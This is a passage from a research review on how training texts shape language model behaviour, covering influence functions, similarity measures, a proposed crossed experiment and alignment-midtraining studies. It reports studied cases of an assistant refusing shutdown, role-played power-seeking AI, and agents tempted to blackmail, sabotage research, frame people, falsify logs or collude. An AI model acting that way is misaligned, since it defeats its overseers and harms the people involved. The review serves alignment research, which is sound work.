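Their most striking result is that influence depends on word order. They tested how much an invented training sentence would influence the completion "Zorald Pfaff" after the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Reworded versions of the sentence kept a high influence as long as the name came after the description of the office. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, to about the same level as when they deleted the office altogether. The remaining influence therefore came from the name alone and not from its connection to the office. They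 found the same pattern with a second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem.

Influence also depended on language order in translation. For an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, most of the 100 most influential training texts had English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the languages reduced the influence of these texts by a factor of at least ten. In the example they print, influence fell by a factor of about four, from 0.116 to 0.030. This was close to the 0.020 for a version with only the Mandarin.

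Word order, which Jaccard similarity ignores, can therefore determine whether a text is relevant or nearly irrelevant. "Pangolin answers in German" and "German is the language Pangolin answers in" may train different predictions, so the safest design for experiments on descriptions would include both orders. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that full training might still teach a model to use a fact in the reverse order, through changes too large for the formula to capture.

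The most influential texts also differed with model size. One test item was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In the model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were unrelated to its subject; one was about Israeli coalition politics. In the model with 52 billion parameters, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer asks why its crew has to leave, and another was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. These texts share few words with the reply, but they share its theme of wanting to survive.

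In two other replies, the assistant played a power-seeking AI. The texts that most influenced the larger model's versions of these replies were almost all articles about the dangers of such systems. Grosse and colleagues conclude that role-playing comes both from imitating examples and from learning explicit descriptions of how certain agents behave. Descriptions of a behaviour can therefore have high influence, as demonstrations can.

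The lists of influential texts may look more sensible than the raw scores would, because Grosse and colleagues usually skipped texts whose influence came from only a few tokens. These texts often seemed irrelevant, so they were treated as spurious, though the researchers didn't know whether they were errors. The finetuned assistant also wrote the replies, while the influence scores came from smaller, pretrained models.

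### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used the same method to ask whether models retrieve answers they have read or apply a procedure. They took two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical queries. Then they checked whether the answer to each query appeared in its 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%.

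| Queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably accounts for its lower figure. For reasoning, the sample did contain some of the answers. In a random subset of the documents, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic queries. The documents containing them did not rank in the top 500 for influence, although a search for matching numbers would have put them near the top.

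The documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions often described a method. For questions about the slope of a line, documents that gave the procedure in code or as a formula appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 queries in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document's influence on one slope question also correlated with its influence on others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual queries mostly showed no such correlation, and neither did most control queries, which looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

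This is good evidence that influence can detect a shared procedure behind different surface details. It is weaker evidence about how models reason, because the sample covered only part of the pretraining data and the most important documents could be too rare to appear in it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

### Testing influence by retraining

None of these studies showed that the high-influence texts had taught the model the property in question. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They removed every training text with a certain property and trained a second model on the rest. If the full model got a test item right and the filtered model got it wrong, the removed texts had probably taught the full model that item. They then checked whether those texts ranked highest by influence.

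They trained small models of the GPT-2 type, with 125 million or 356 million parameters, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. Each grammatical test item was a pair of sentences that differed only in the pattern, for example "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". To rank a training text, they subtracted its influence on the wrong sentence from its influence on the right one:

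$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-)$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sentences have in common, such as topic and format. It would also suit behavioural experiments. For Meinke and Evans's chats, the score would be a text's influence on the advice minus its influence on the refusal.

The measure of success was precision in the top ten, which is the share of the ten highest-ranked texts that had the removed property. The table shows the results for the grammatical patterns with the largest training set.

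| Pattern | Accuracy, full / filtered model | Items used | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantifier ("There are few cars") | 98.1 / 91.3 | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Words that need a negative or similar context ("not … anymore") | 86.0 / 54.0 | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word order ("Which girls ran?") | 58.7 / 44.5 | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
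| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 75.0 / 49.9 | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

*Accuracy and precision in percent. Items used are those that only the full model got right.*

K-FAC was best for all four patterns, but its precision ranged from 30% to 86%. For facts, TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC. The best precision for facts was 35% for a model trained on a mixed corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. Picking texts at random would score close to zero for a fact, since the sentences about it are a tiny part of the roughly 5 million ranked.

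Many of the apparent misses may have been relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" also shows that a boy goes with masculine pronouns. For facts, a text counted as a hit only if it mentioned both entities. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten texts did, and another 66% mentioned one. Some of these were probably errors that arose because Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives very short texts too much weight. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top texts.

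The filters were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for question word order missed 38% of the relevant sentences, and 38% of those it selected were irrelevant. Facts were hard to isolate. Removing the sentences relevant to them lowered accuracy by less than four points, which left 52 usable facts in the mixed corpus and 261 in Wikipedia.

If influence scores reflect what taught the model a pattern, precision should be clearly higher on items the model learned from the removed texts than on other items. It was higher for most patterns and thresholds, but the gap was small for reflexives and question word order. The scores for these two patterns may therefore partly reflect sentence similarity that had little to do with learning. The study also used small models and one training run per condition, so its precision figures may not hold for current models.

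### Influence compared with BM25

For reflexives, BM25 had a precision of 100%, against 30% for K-FAC, but the test almost guaranteed BM25's perfect score. Sindlinger and colleagues identified reflexive sentences by their word forms, so any sentence with "himself" counted as a hit. Subtracting BM25's score for "The boy hurt herself" from its score for "The boy hurt himself" leaves only the difference between the pronouns, so BM25 was in effect searching for "himself".

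BM25 did about as well as K-FAC on question word order and worse than the best influence method on the other two patterns and on facts. The comparison on facts was unfair to BM25. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels "Paris", so BM25 favoured any sentence that mentioned France. It did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues used only the score for the correct sentence.

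BM25 outperformed other methods in earlier studies of fact tracing. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) finetuned a model on facts it had not learned, and BM25 found the relevant texts better than TracIn or embedding similarity did. Chang and colleagues (2025), who introduced TrackStar, also found that BM25 was better at retrieving texts that state a given fact.

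These results favour BM25 for finding statements of a fact, which usually name both entities. They don't show which score better predicts the effect of training on a text. A model may have learned a fact from so many sources that no single statement of it has much effect, and texts that mention only one entity may have shifted the answer. To compare the methods on transfer, a researcher would have to remove each method's top texts in turn, retrain each time, and see which removal changes the behaviour more.

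For alignment experiments, the grammatical results are a better guide than the factual ones, because a behaviour such as refusing to blackmail someone has no distinctive keyword. But the total loss on a reply about blackmail also reflects the reply's topic, tone and chat format. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Kowal and colleagues (2026), who found that measuring influence on the loss picked out texts about general concepts in the query instead of the trait under study. Measuring influence on an internal representation of the trait targeted the trait more directly.

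### The circularity objection

Influence is an estimate of how much a text changed the model's loss on the test items. Suppose an experiment finds that descriptions changed a behaviour more widely than demonstrations did. Explaining this by the descriptions' higher influence on the test items would be circular, because it would only restate that the descriptions changed the behaviour more. The declarative and procedural labels risked the same circularity when researchers sorted texts by what the model had learned from them.

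In Yeh and colleagues' decomposition, the similarity term depends on how the trained model responds to the two texts being compared. If training made the model treat a description and a test item as related, the influence score will be high, but that relation is what the researcher wanted to explain. Lexical overlap and embedding similarity avoid this problem because neither uses the trained model.

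The objection doesn't make influence meaningless. An estimate of influence can be wrong, as the low precision for reflexives suggests, so a study that compares it with measured transfer may find that the two disagree. Such a study tests how good the estimate is, but it doesn't show which property of a text made it transfer.

### Three possible replies

A researcher can compute influence before finetuning by taking all the gradients from the base model, which hasn't yet trained on any of the candidate texts. The scores then don't depend on the results of finetuning, so those results can prove them wrong. This removes the circularity, at least for prediction. A high score still shows only that the base model connects two texts. This is informative about earlier training but doesn't identify the feature that connects them.

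The reply does not apply to pretraining data. Grosse and colleagues used a model that had not been finetuned, but it had already trained on the texts they were scoring. Ruis and colleagues took document gradients from the base model and query gradients from the finetuned one, so their scores also depend partly on the outcome.

Scores from before finetuning can also miss large effects. If the one-parameter model starts with only (1, 1) and (2, 2), it fits the test point perfectly, so the test gradient is zero. The formula then predicts that adding (1, 3) will have no effect, although the test loss rises from 0 to 0.5. The same would happen with a model that already behaves well. If it chooses between two replies and gives the good one a probability of 0.99, the gradient of its loss is only 1% as large as the gradient of the log-odds, so a harmful training text would seem almost irrelevant.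 Measuring influence on the log-odds avoids this failure, but the estimate still describes a small step from the base model, whereas finetuning takes many.

Influence measured on one set of test items can be used to predict transfer to a separate set. The correlations across slope questions in Ruis and colleagues' study suggest this could work for behaviours that share a procedure. It probably would not work for facts, where the correlations were mostly absent.

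To be useful, the second set of test items should differ from the first in wording, topic and format. If the first asks about an infected ear and the second about an infected toe, measuring influence on both is nearly the same as taking one measurement twice. Sindlinger and colleagues' results show how closely influence can follow wording. Among the texts that K-FAC correctly retrieved for reflexives in the largest model, 96.3% contained the same pronoun as the test sentence, and only 3.5% contained a different one. Influence on "himself" would therefore be a poor guide to which texts teach "themselves". The researcher would measure transfer to the second set by actually training a model. Even then, the result would show that influence carries over between items, but not why.

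The researcher can instead treat influence as the outcome, and test how well lexical overlap, embedding similarity and the declarative or procedural label predict each text's influence on each test item. This fully answers the objection, because influence is no longer used as an explanation. It also gives far more data than retraining. With 1,000 texts and 100 test items, one trained model gives 100,000 scores, whereas each retraining gives the effect of only one change to the training set.

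*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* relates the influence of finetuning examples to attributes such as difficulty. Hard mathematics problems helped with both mathematics and code, while easy programming tasks helped most with code. The researchers then reweighted the training examples accordingly and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 10% to 20% on AIME24, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, and from 33.8% to 35.3% on a programming benchmark. Retraining tested a prediction that the influence scores alone could not confirm, although gains of so few problems could be partly due to chance.

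The weakness of the third reply is that errors in the influence estimate may favour one explanation. If the approximation exaggerates the effect of shared words, lexical overlap will appear to predict influence better than it predicts transfer. There is some reason to worry about this, but also evidence that shared words really do matter. When Matelsky and colleagues measured influence by actual finetuning, without approximating the Hessian, it still depended strongly on words and weakly on meaning. To distinguish a real effect from an error in the approximation, a researcher can finetune separately on texts with high lexical overlap and low estimated influence, and on texts with the reverse.

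## Testing whether distance predicts transfer and whether the label adds anything

A distance score can replace the declarative and procedural labels only if it predicts transfer at least as well as they do. Most studies test a simpler claim, that models do better on tasks resembling their training data. Their results conflict, largely because some studies hold task difficulty fixed and others don't.

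### Two studies with opposite conclusions

In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) compared two large pretraining corpora, C4 and the Pile, with tasks given to models trained on them. One task was to decide whether a post came from a forum on bicycles or one on theoretical computer science. They translated 1,000 English posts into other languages, which made the posts less like the mostly English Pile but left the task the same. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the Pile did best on the English version, whose word frequencies were by far the closest to the Pile's. When they translated only part of each post, accuracy tended to fall smoothly as the translated share grew.

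The relation disappeared across different tasks. Yauney and colleagues correlated accuracy with six measures of similarity across about 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a varied benchmark, using three models and up to two prompt formats for each. Some measures compared word pairs or embeddings, and others used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. None of the 30 correlations was significant after a correction for the number of tests. For the cosine between a test item and its closest training document, the correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.14.

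This is weaker evidence against similarity than it appears. With 16 tasks and the corrected threshold of p < 0.0017, a correlation had to reach about 0.72 to be significant, and a true correlation of 0.5 would reach that only about one time in ten. The two strongest correlations, −0.67 and −0.64, had the expected sign, since tasks whose word pairs diverged more from the corpus had lower scores. Yauney and colleagues say they have not disproved the similarity hypothesis, and that all the tasks may have been too similar to the corpora for the differences to matter.

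Their results for individual test items are harder to dismiss. Within a task, the items Pythia got right were not significantly closer to any training document than the items it got wrong. For a model finetuned on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, accuracy on an item was unrelated to the item's similarity to the finetuning data.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues replied that similarity can explain significant variance in performance if researchers measure it the right way. They took 1,000 of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and added up to three paraphrases of each, an exact copy or both to a finetuning set of about 100,000 examples. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on each version of the set. An exact copy multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.9. Three paraphrases multiplied them by about 1.8, assuming the regression used its software's default coding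 for ordered categories.

The density of training texts around a question also predicted accuracy and perplexity. The reported z value of over 16,000 for accuracy probably reflects a numerical problem in the fit, because the planted texts that caused the improvement had z values of at most 8.2. The perplexity result, with a t value of −23.9, is more believable.

On pretraining data, the results depended on the measure. For random passages from the Pile, Pythia's perplexity was lower where the nearest 1,000 windows of text were denser, but slightly higher where a random sample of windows was denser. For MMLU questions, the density of the nearest windows did not predict the perplexity of the question (p = 0.95), but the average distance to the nearest ten windows did. Density weakly predicted the perplexity of the right answer. The regression tables give slopes and p-values but not how much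 variance the measures explain, and with 10,000 or more test texts even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

Difficulty is probably the main reason the two studies disagree. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave every question its own baseline in the regression, so they compared the same question across models that had and had not trained on copies of it. Yauney and colleagues also found a clear relation with the translated forum posts, which kept the task constant, but difficulty varied freely across BIG-bench Lite. They showed how much difficulty can matter by asking instead whether the same forum posts had been posted before or after noon. Similarity to the Pile was nearly the same, but accuracy was at chance.

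The studies covered different ranges of similarity, since planted copies are far closer to the test than the closest text in a corpus is to most benchmark items. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also divided the corpus into shorter pieces.

### Later tests

Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, found the same contrast between controlled and natural comparisons. They measured how much a finetuned model gained from having some of the finetuning data in its pretraining, and expected the gain to be larger for data unlike the rest of the pretraining corpus. For English-to-Japanese translation, they varied the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining from 0 to 10%, and every measure of similarity correlated with the gain at above 0.85 in absolute value. Among chemistry, music and mathematical proofs, which domain was closest to the corpus depended on the measure.

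Only one of the six measures, the loss after finetuning, correctly ranked the three domains by gain. Three domains can be ranked in six ways, so if all six measures had ranked them at random, one would have been right on average. The loss after finetuning is also a poor measure of distance, because it comes from the finetuned model and is part of the formula for the gain.

Yauney and colleagues suggested testing for a causal effect by pretraining on corpora chosen to be more or less similar to a task. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) comes close to that experiment. It ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trained a classifier to recognise the top 10%, and by default kept the highest-scoring tenth of the corpus's tokens. Models trained on the selected text improved. This is better evidence than a correlation, but documents that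 resemble benchmark questions may also be better written or more informative, which could explain some of the improvement.

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come closest to producing a curve of transfer against distance. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on 64 programming problems and tested it on problems at increasing distances from them. They compared supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates reference solutions, with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for programs that pass a set of tests. The table compares the two methods when each model solved about 60% of the training problems.

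| Test problem | Cosine with the training problem | Difficulty rating | Gain, supervised | Gain, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem, answer in another programming language | 1.00 | 1706 | +17 | +30 |
| Same task, new story | 0.51 | 1736 | +2 | +10 |
| Different problem, same type of algorithm | 0.37 | 1905 | −5 | +9 |
| Unrelated problem | 0.35 | 2076 | 0 | +13 |

*Gains in percentage points over the untrained model. The cosine compares problem statements only.*

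Most of the decline happens between the first two rows, where difficulty hardly changes, so distance is the more likely cause. In the lower rows, the problems also get harder. Output distance has an effect on its own. In the first row, the supervised model gained 35 points on the original problems in Python, but only half as much on the same problems in C++.

### Writing near and far texts of both kinds

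None of these studies compares descriptions with demonstrations. The code-library study by Zhang and colleagues came close by including a model finetuned on the library's own source code. That model's success rate was 19.8%, slightly lower than with no finetuning and 28 points lower than when the same model was trained on the exercises. The source code specifies what the library does and the exercises demonstrate how to use it, so the declarative or procedural label could explain the gap, but so could distance, because the exercises also looked much more like the test problems.

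A crossed design separates the two explanations by including all four combinations of distance and label. For the test question "How can I deal with an ear that's infected?", the texts could be as follows.

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstration** | "How can I treat an ear that's infected?", with advice | "Any remedy for otitis?", with advice |
| **Description** | "If asked how to deal with an ear that's infected, the assistant gives advice" | "The assistant helps people who have otitis" |

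A near description shouldn't quote a whole exchange, because it would then contain a demonstration. The near description and the near demonstration should also be about equally far from the test question. Here the demonstration's question has a Jaccard similarity of 0.70 with the test question, and the description only 0.44. Changing the demonstration's question to "How should someone treat an ear that's infected?" lowers its score to 0.42, which is close enough. Researchers can generate many versions of each text and keep those whose scores match on both words and embeddings.

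All four sets should have the same content and the same number of paraphrases, passes through the training data and tokens that count toward the loss. The same person or model should write all of them, and raters who don't know the purpose of the experiment should check that they are equally accurate and clear.

The researcher then measures all three distances, taking the gradients for influence from the base model, and, before training anything, records which measure is the main one. Each model trains on one of the four sets, mixed with the same unrelated data. A control model trains on the unrelated data and neutral text of the same length. Transfer is the difference in the tested behaviour between a model and the control model with the same random seed, which fixes the order of the training data and other random choices.

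The test items should range from slight rewordings of the training texts to new topics and formats. The experiment should also include many behaviours, since a result for one might depend on some peculiarity of its texts. With 20 unrelated behaviours, one model can learn five from each of the four sets. Rotating the assignment over four models pairs every behaviour with every set.

### The regression

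If each model trains on only one kind of text, the analysis is a regression of transfer on distance, label and their product:

$$T_{ij}=a+b\,D_{ij}+c\,L_j+e\,D_{ij}L_j+u_i+v_j$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the transfer to test item $i$ in model $j$, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between that item and the model's training texts. The label $L_j$ is 0 for demonstrations and 1 for descriptions. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ give each test item and each training run its own baseline. Without $v_j$, the regression would treat 100 test items in one model as 100 independent experiments. In the rotated design, the label varies between behaviours within a model, so $L_j$ becomes $L_{ij}$.

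The coefficient $a$ is the expected transfer from a demonstration at distance zero, and $b$ is the change in transfer for each unit of distance. If nearer texts transfer more, $b$ is negative. The coefficient $c$ is the advantage of descriptions over demonstrations at distance zero, and $e$ is how much less transfer descriptions lose for each unit of distance. The claim that descriptions teach a principle that models apply widely is therefore mainly a claim that $e$ is positive.

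The table gives two sets of invented results, with distance coded as 0 for near and 1 for far.

| | First invented set | Second invented set |
|---|---|---|
| Near demonstrations | 12 | 12 |
| Far demonstrations | 4 | 4 |
| Near descriptions | 11 | 10 |
| Far descriptions | 3 | 9 |
| Effect of distance, $b$ | −8 | −8 |
| Effect of label, $c$ | −1 | −2 |
| Interaction, $e$ | 0 | +7 |

*Gains in percentage points.*

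In the first set, near demonstrations and far descriptions differ by 9 points. The usual comparison attributes this whole gap to the label, while the crossed design attributes 8 points to distance and 1 to the label.

In the second set the label matters a great deal, because demonstrations lose 8 points with distance and descriptions lose only 1. The usual comparison would show demonstrations ahead by 3 points, even though descriptions are ahead by 5 among far texts. Using distance alone would also be misleading, because no single slope fits both kinds of text.

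When $e$ is not zero, the value of $c$ depends on where distance zero is. In the second set, coding near as −0.5 and far as +0.5 changes $c$ from −2 to +1.5, because $c$ then measures the average advantage of descriptions instead of their advantage among near texts. Few descriptions will have a real distance of zero, so researchers should subtract the average distance before fitting the regression or report the label's effect at several distances.

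The programming results above are an example of a difference with little interaction, with the training method in place of the label. Reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised finetuning by 13, 8, 14 and 13 points in the four rows. The advantage is fairly constant, so $c$ would be about 12 and $e$ close to zero. Reinforcement learning seems to have improved the model's programming in general, in addition to whatever it taught about particular problems. The pattern was less regular when the models had learned fewer of the training problems.

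### How many training runs are enough

Whether an effect of 1 point is detectable depends on how much results vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated their whole code-library procedure four times with each of three models, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.33 to 1.49 points. If each cell has $n$ runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the label's average effect and $2\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the interaction.

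With five runs per cell and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.67 points for the label effect and 1.34 for the interaction. The 7-point interaction in the second invented set would be obvious, but the 1-point label effect in the first would be indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take nine runs per cell for the label effect and 36 for the interaction.

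An estimate close to zero is evidence that the label adds nothing only if its confidence interval excludes effects large enough to matter. A second test is to fit the regression on some of the behaviours, with and without the label terms, and compare how well the two versions predict transfer for the rest.

### How the test can go wrong

The most basic failure is an empty cell. If the experiment has only near demonstrations and far descriptions, the 9-point gap in the first set could come entirely from distance, entirely from the label, or from any mix of the two. A milder form of the problem occurs when all four cells contain texts but most demonstrations are still nearer than most descriptions. The signs are a high correlation between distance and label and wide confidence intervals for both effects. At a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each estimate is about ten times what it would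 be if distance and label were uncorrelated.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, also had correlated predictors. A word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity to the preceding words together explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that models gave to words. But one version of the similarity measure had a correlation of almost 0.7 with frequency, so its relation to the models' predictions might have been an effect of frequency. They therefore tested whether similarity still added anything once the regression included the other two predictors. The label should be tested in the same way, in a regression that already includes distance.

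The measures may also disagree. Yauney and colleagues found no significant correlations between different kinds of similarity measure across the BIG-bench Lite tasks, although two versions of cosine similarity correlated at 0.95. In a crossed experiment, disagreement would show up as a label effect that is large when the regression uses word overlap and vanishes when it uses embeddings. The label could then be a proxy for similarity in meaning that word overlap missed. Researchers should report the regression for all three measures and examine the texts on which the measures differ most.

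Distance can also be confounded with difficulty, as it was in the lower rows of the programming table. *What's in a Tree* (2026) pretrained models on one artificial language and finetuned them on another, for 81 pairs of languages. The difficulty of finetuning depended almost entirely on the second language, mainly on how unpredictable it was and how far apart related tokens could be. A formula with four parameters, only one of which involved the first language, accounted for 82–99% of the variance.

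A warning sign of this confounding is that the base model does worse on the far test items. The baseline $u_i$ removes differences in how much each item improves on average, but only if the same item is near the training texts for some models and far from them for others, which the rotated design ensures. Measuring transfer in log-odds also helps, because an item that the base model gets right 95% of the time can't improve by 12 percentage points.

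Text quality can also vary with distance, for instance if near texts are easy to write well and far ones come out vague. If the near texts also improve performance on unrelated control tasks, they are probably better training data in general. The regression can include raters' quality scores as another predictor, but rewriting the weak texts is safer.

Choosing the measure after seeing the results makes almost any hypothesis look good. Three kinds of distance, three ways to combine the scores, and separate scores for inputs and outputs give 18 candidates. If the candidates were independent and none was related to transfer, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level would be 60%. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 5%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried eight combinations of kernel and bandwidth and reported a small selection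 in the main text. The usual sign of this problem is that the chosen measure stops predicting transfer on a new set of behaviours. Researchers can avoid it by naming the main measure in advance, or by choosing it on half of the behaviours and testing it on the other half.

### Unstable checkpoints

Results can also depend on which pretraining checkpoint the researcher starts from. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested checkpoints on prompts containing simple sums whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 solved 81% of these final sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. At 2.19 trillion, it continued the count instead of working out the sum.

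Finetuning results were unstable too. Training on insecure code made some checkpoints more misaligned and others slightly safer, so an experiment on a single checkpoint could get the direction of the effect wrong. Scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so they didn't reveal the problem. Merging five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings in the sums test but didn't remove them.

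Even completed models can differ in this way. *Pythia* has ten public pretraining runs that differ only in their random seed. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) finetuned these models on facts about invented people and places, then tested them on questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 54% among models with 410 million parameters. But Michaelov and colleagues found that models' probabilities for individual words developed in almost the same way across pretraining seeds. Models can therefore agree closely on ordinary text and still generalise differently from the same finetuning data.

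Repeating the finetuning with new seeds does not reveal this variation, because every run starts from the same base model. Researchers should repeat the crossed design on several checkpoints, or on several pretraining runs if available. Any difference between checkpoints that affects all four cells equally will cancel out of the distance and label effects. If $c$ or $e$ changes sign between checkpoints, the result applies only to those checkpoints, not to descriptions and demonstrations in general.

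### The removal check

The crossed design requires new texts. With an existing training set, researchers can instead delete the texts nearest to the test, retrain the model, and compare it with a model retrained after the same amount of text was deleted at random. If near texts cause most of the transfer, deleting them should lower test performance more than random deletion does.

Zhang and colleagues ran this check on their programming exercises. They deleted every exercise that called exactly the same library functions as some test problem, and every exercise whose problem statement or solution was in the top 5% for similarity. Success rates after this deletion and after random deletion differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Given the variation between their repeated runs, a single pair of models could differ by 2 points or more by chance, so this comparison can't exclude a small effect. But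 they repeated the check on a third model with training sets of several sizes and again found almost no difference, which makes a large effect of the nearest exercises unlikely.

Larger deletions would be more informative than this one, which removed only 8% of the exercises. Deleting 10%, 30% and 60% of the texts would show whether losing the nearest ones eventually becomes worse than losing random ones. Researchers should also choose the texts to delete separately for each test item. Zhang and colleagues ranked exercises by their similarity to any test problem, so a problem without very close matches may have kept all its nearest exercises.

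Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran a related experiment but call the results inconclusive. They sorted the finetuning questions by subject and left out one group of subjects at a time, which removed 2,000 to 4,000 of about 100,000 questions. Density fell for test questions in the missing subjects, as expected, but the changes in accuracy were small and inconsistent. Leaving out mathematics seemed to affect biology most. Removing such a small share of the data may have had little effect because Llama 2 had already learned about these subjects in pretraining.

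In a mixed set of chats and documents, the texts nearest the test items will mostly be demonstrations, so comparing their deletion with an ordinary random deletion would confuse distance with the label. The random deletion should therefore remove as many descriptions, as many demonstrations and as much total text as the deletion of the nearest texts. To test the label itself, researchers can delete descriptions from one copy of the training set and demonstrations from another, choosing texts at the same distance from the test items. If the two deletions reduce transfer equally, the label adds nothing at that distance.

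## What alignment training studies show when read by distance

Distance alone can't explain the results of two alignment studies from 2026 that come close to being experiments on distance. OpenAI kept the training texts fixed and used more distant tests, and most of the effect disappeared. Anthropic instead varied the training texts while keeping the same tests, and the best of the more distant texts still had a large effect.

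### Stories about AIs, tested at three distances

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, examines whether stories about AI systems change how a model behaves. OpenAI used three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini. Two of them went through midtraining, which is training on selected documents after pretraining but before the model learns to work as an assistant. One trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which an AI behaves well, and the other on the same number of documents in which an AI misbehaves. All three copies then had the same training on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

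The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions that each offer an AI a good option and a bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues then generated thousands of documents for each of the 2,671 questions that drew on articles about AI safety. In each document, an AI in a similar situation picks one of the options, and the text explains why it rejected the other. The formats include news reports, research papers and science fiction, so these texts are mainly descriptions. The other 1,503 questions drew on textbook chapters and had no documents of their own.

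If OpenAI spread its documents evenly, there were about 86 for each article question, so these questions were very close to the training texts. OpenAI considered the textbook questions slightly further away and its other tests further still.

| Tests | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Article questions | Good stories best, no stories next, bad stories worst |
| Textbook questions | Same order, smaller differences |
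| Seven chat tests | Good and bad stories about equal on five, with opposite results on the other two |
| Agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks | No significant difference on average |

Some results were the opposite. On a chat test that posed hard trade-offs about human well-being, the model trained on stories about misbehaving AIs did better than the model trained on stories about well-behaved ones. The model trained on the good stories did better on a blackmail test. On every chat test, both models behaved at least as well as the model trained on no stories, and on these two tests they behaved much better. In the agentic tests, the model trained on good stories scored highest on collusion between agents and on falsifying logs, and lowest on checking long documents.

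OpenAI has no firm explanation. One hypothesis is that stories of either kind make alignment failures more salient, so the model picks up good behaviour faster in later training. This would fit a distance measure based on topic. Good and bad stories describe the same situations in much the same vocabulary, so they probably have nearly equal word overlap and embedding similarity with a test about blackmail. The two sets pushed the model in opposite directions on the nearest questions, but mostly in the same direction on the distant tests where they had a clear effect. The subject of the stories may have carried over further than the behaviour they encouraged.

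OpenAI left out safety training, which developers normally include, to isolate the effect of the stories. Safety training could strengthen or hide such an effect. The tests also differ in more than distance, since choosing between two printed options is a very different task from working through a long assignment with tools.

In Tice and colleagues' results, the effect of training doesn't decline steadily with distance. Before any chat training, good stories cut their model's rate of bad choices from 45% to 9% on article questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out textbook questions. In log-odds, the reductions are 2.1 and 2.3, so the textbook questions improved at least as much. Bad stories raised the rate from 45% to 51% on article questions but left it at 40% on textbook questions. The textbook questions may not be much further from the training text than the article questions, because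 the same model wrote both sets in the same format and on similar themes.

### Near scenarios and distant advice

Kutasov and colleagues used three tests in which an AI agent is tempted to pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time on average. The researchers first tried training on similar scenarios. They generated tens of thousands of these and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Finetuning on them lowered the rate only to 15%.

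Next, they generated new responses to the scenarios with extra instructions in the system prompt, and removed the instructions before training. The most effective instructions told the model to oppose deception, acknowledge uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. The assistant behaved well in both the original and the new responses, but the new ones were more likely to discuss ethics. In an excerpt from one new response, the assistant explains that changing performance data would be falsification and decides to raise its objection through proper channels. In one from the first set, it spends most of its reasoning on boat repairs and a rival system's flaws before declining to sabotage the rival. Training on the best of the new sets lowered the rate to about 3%.

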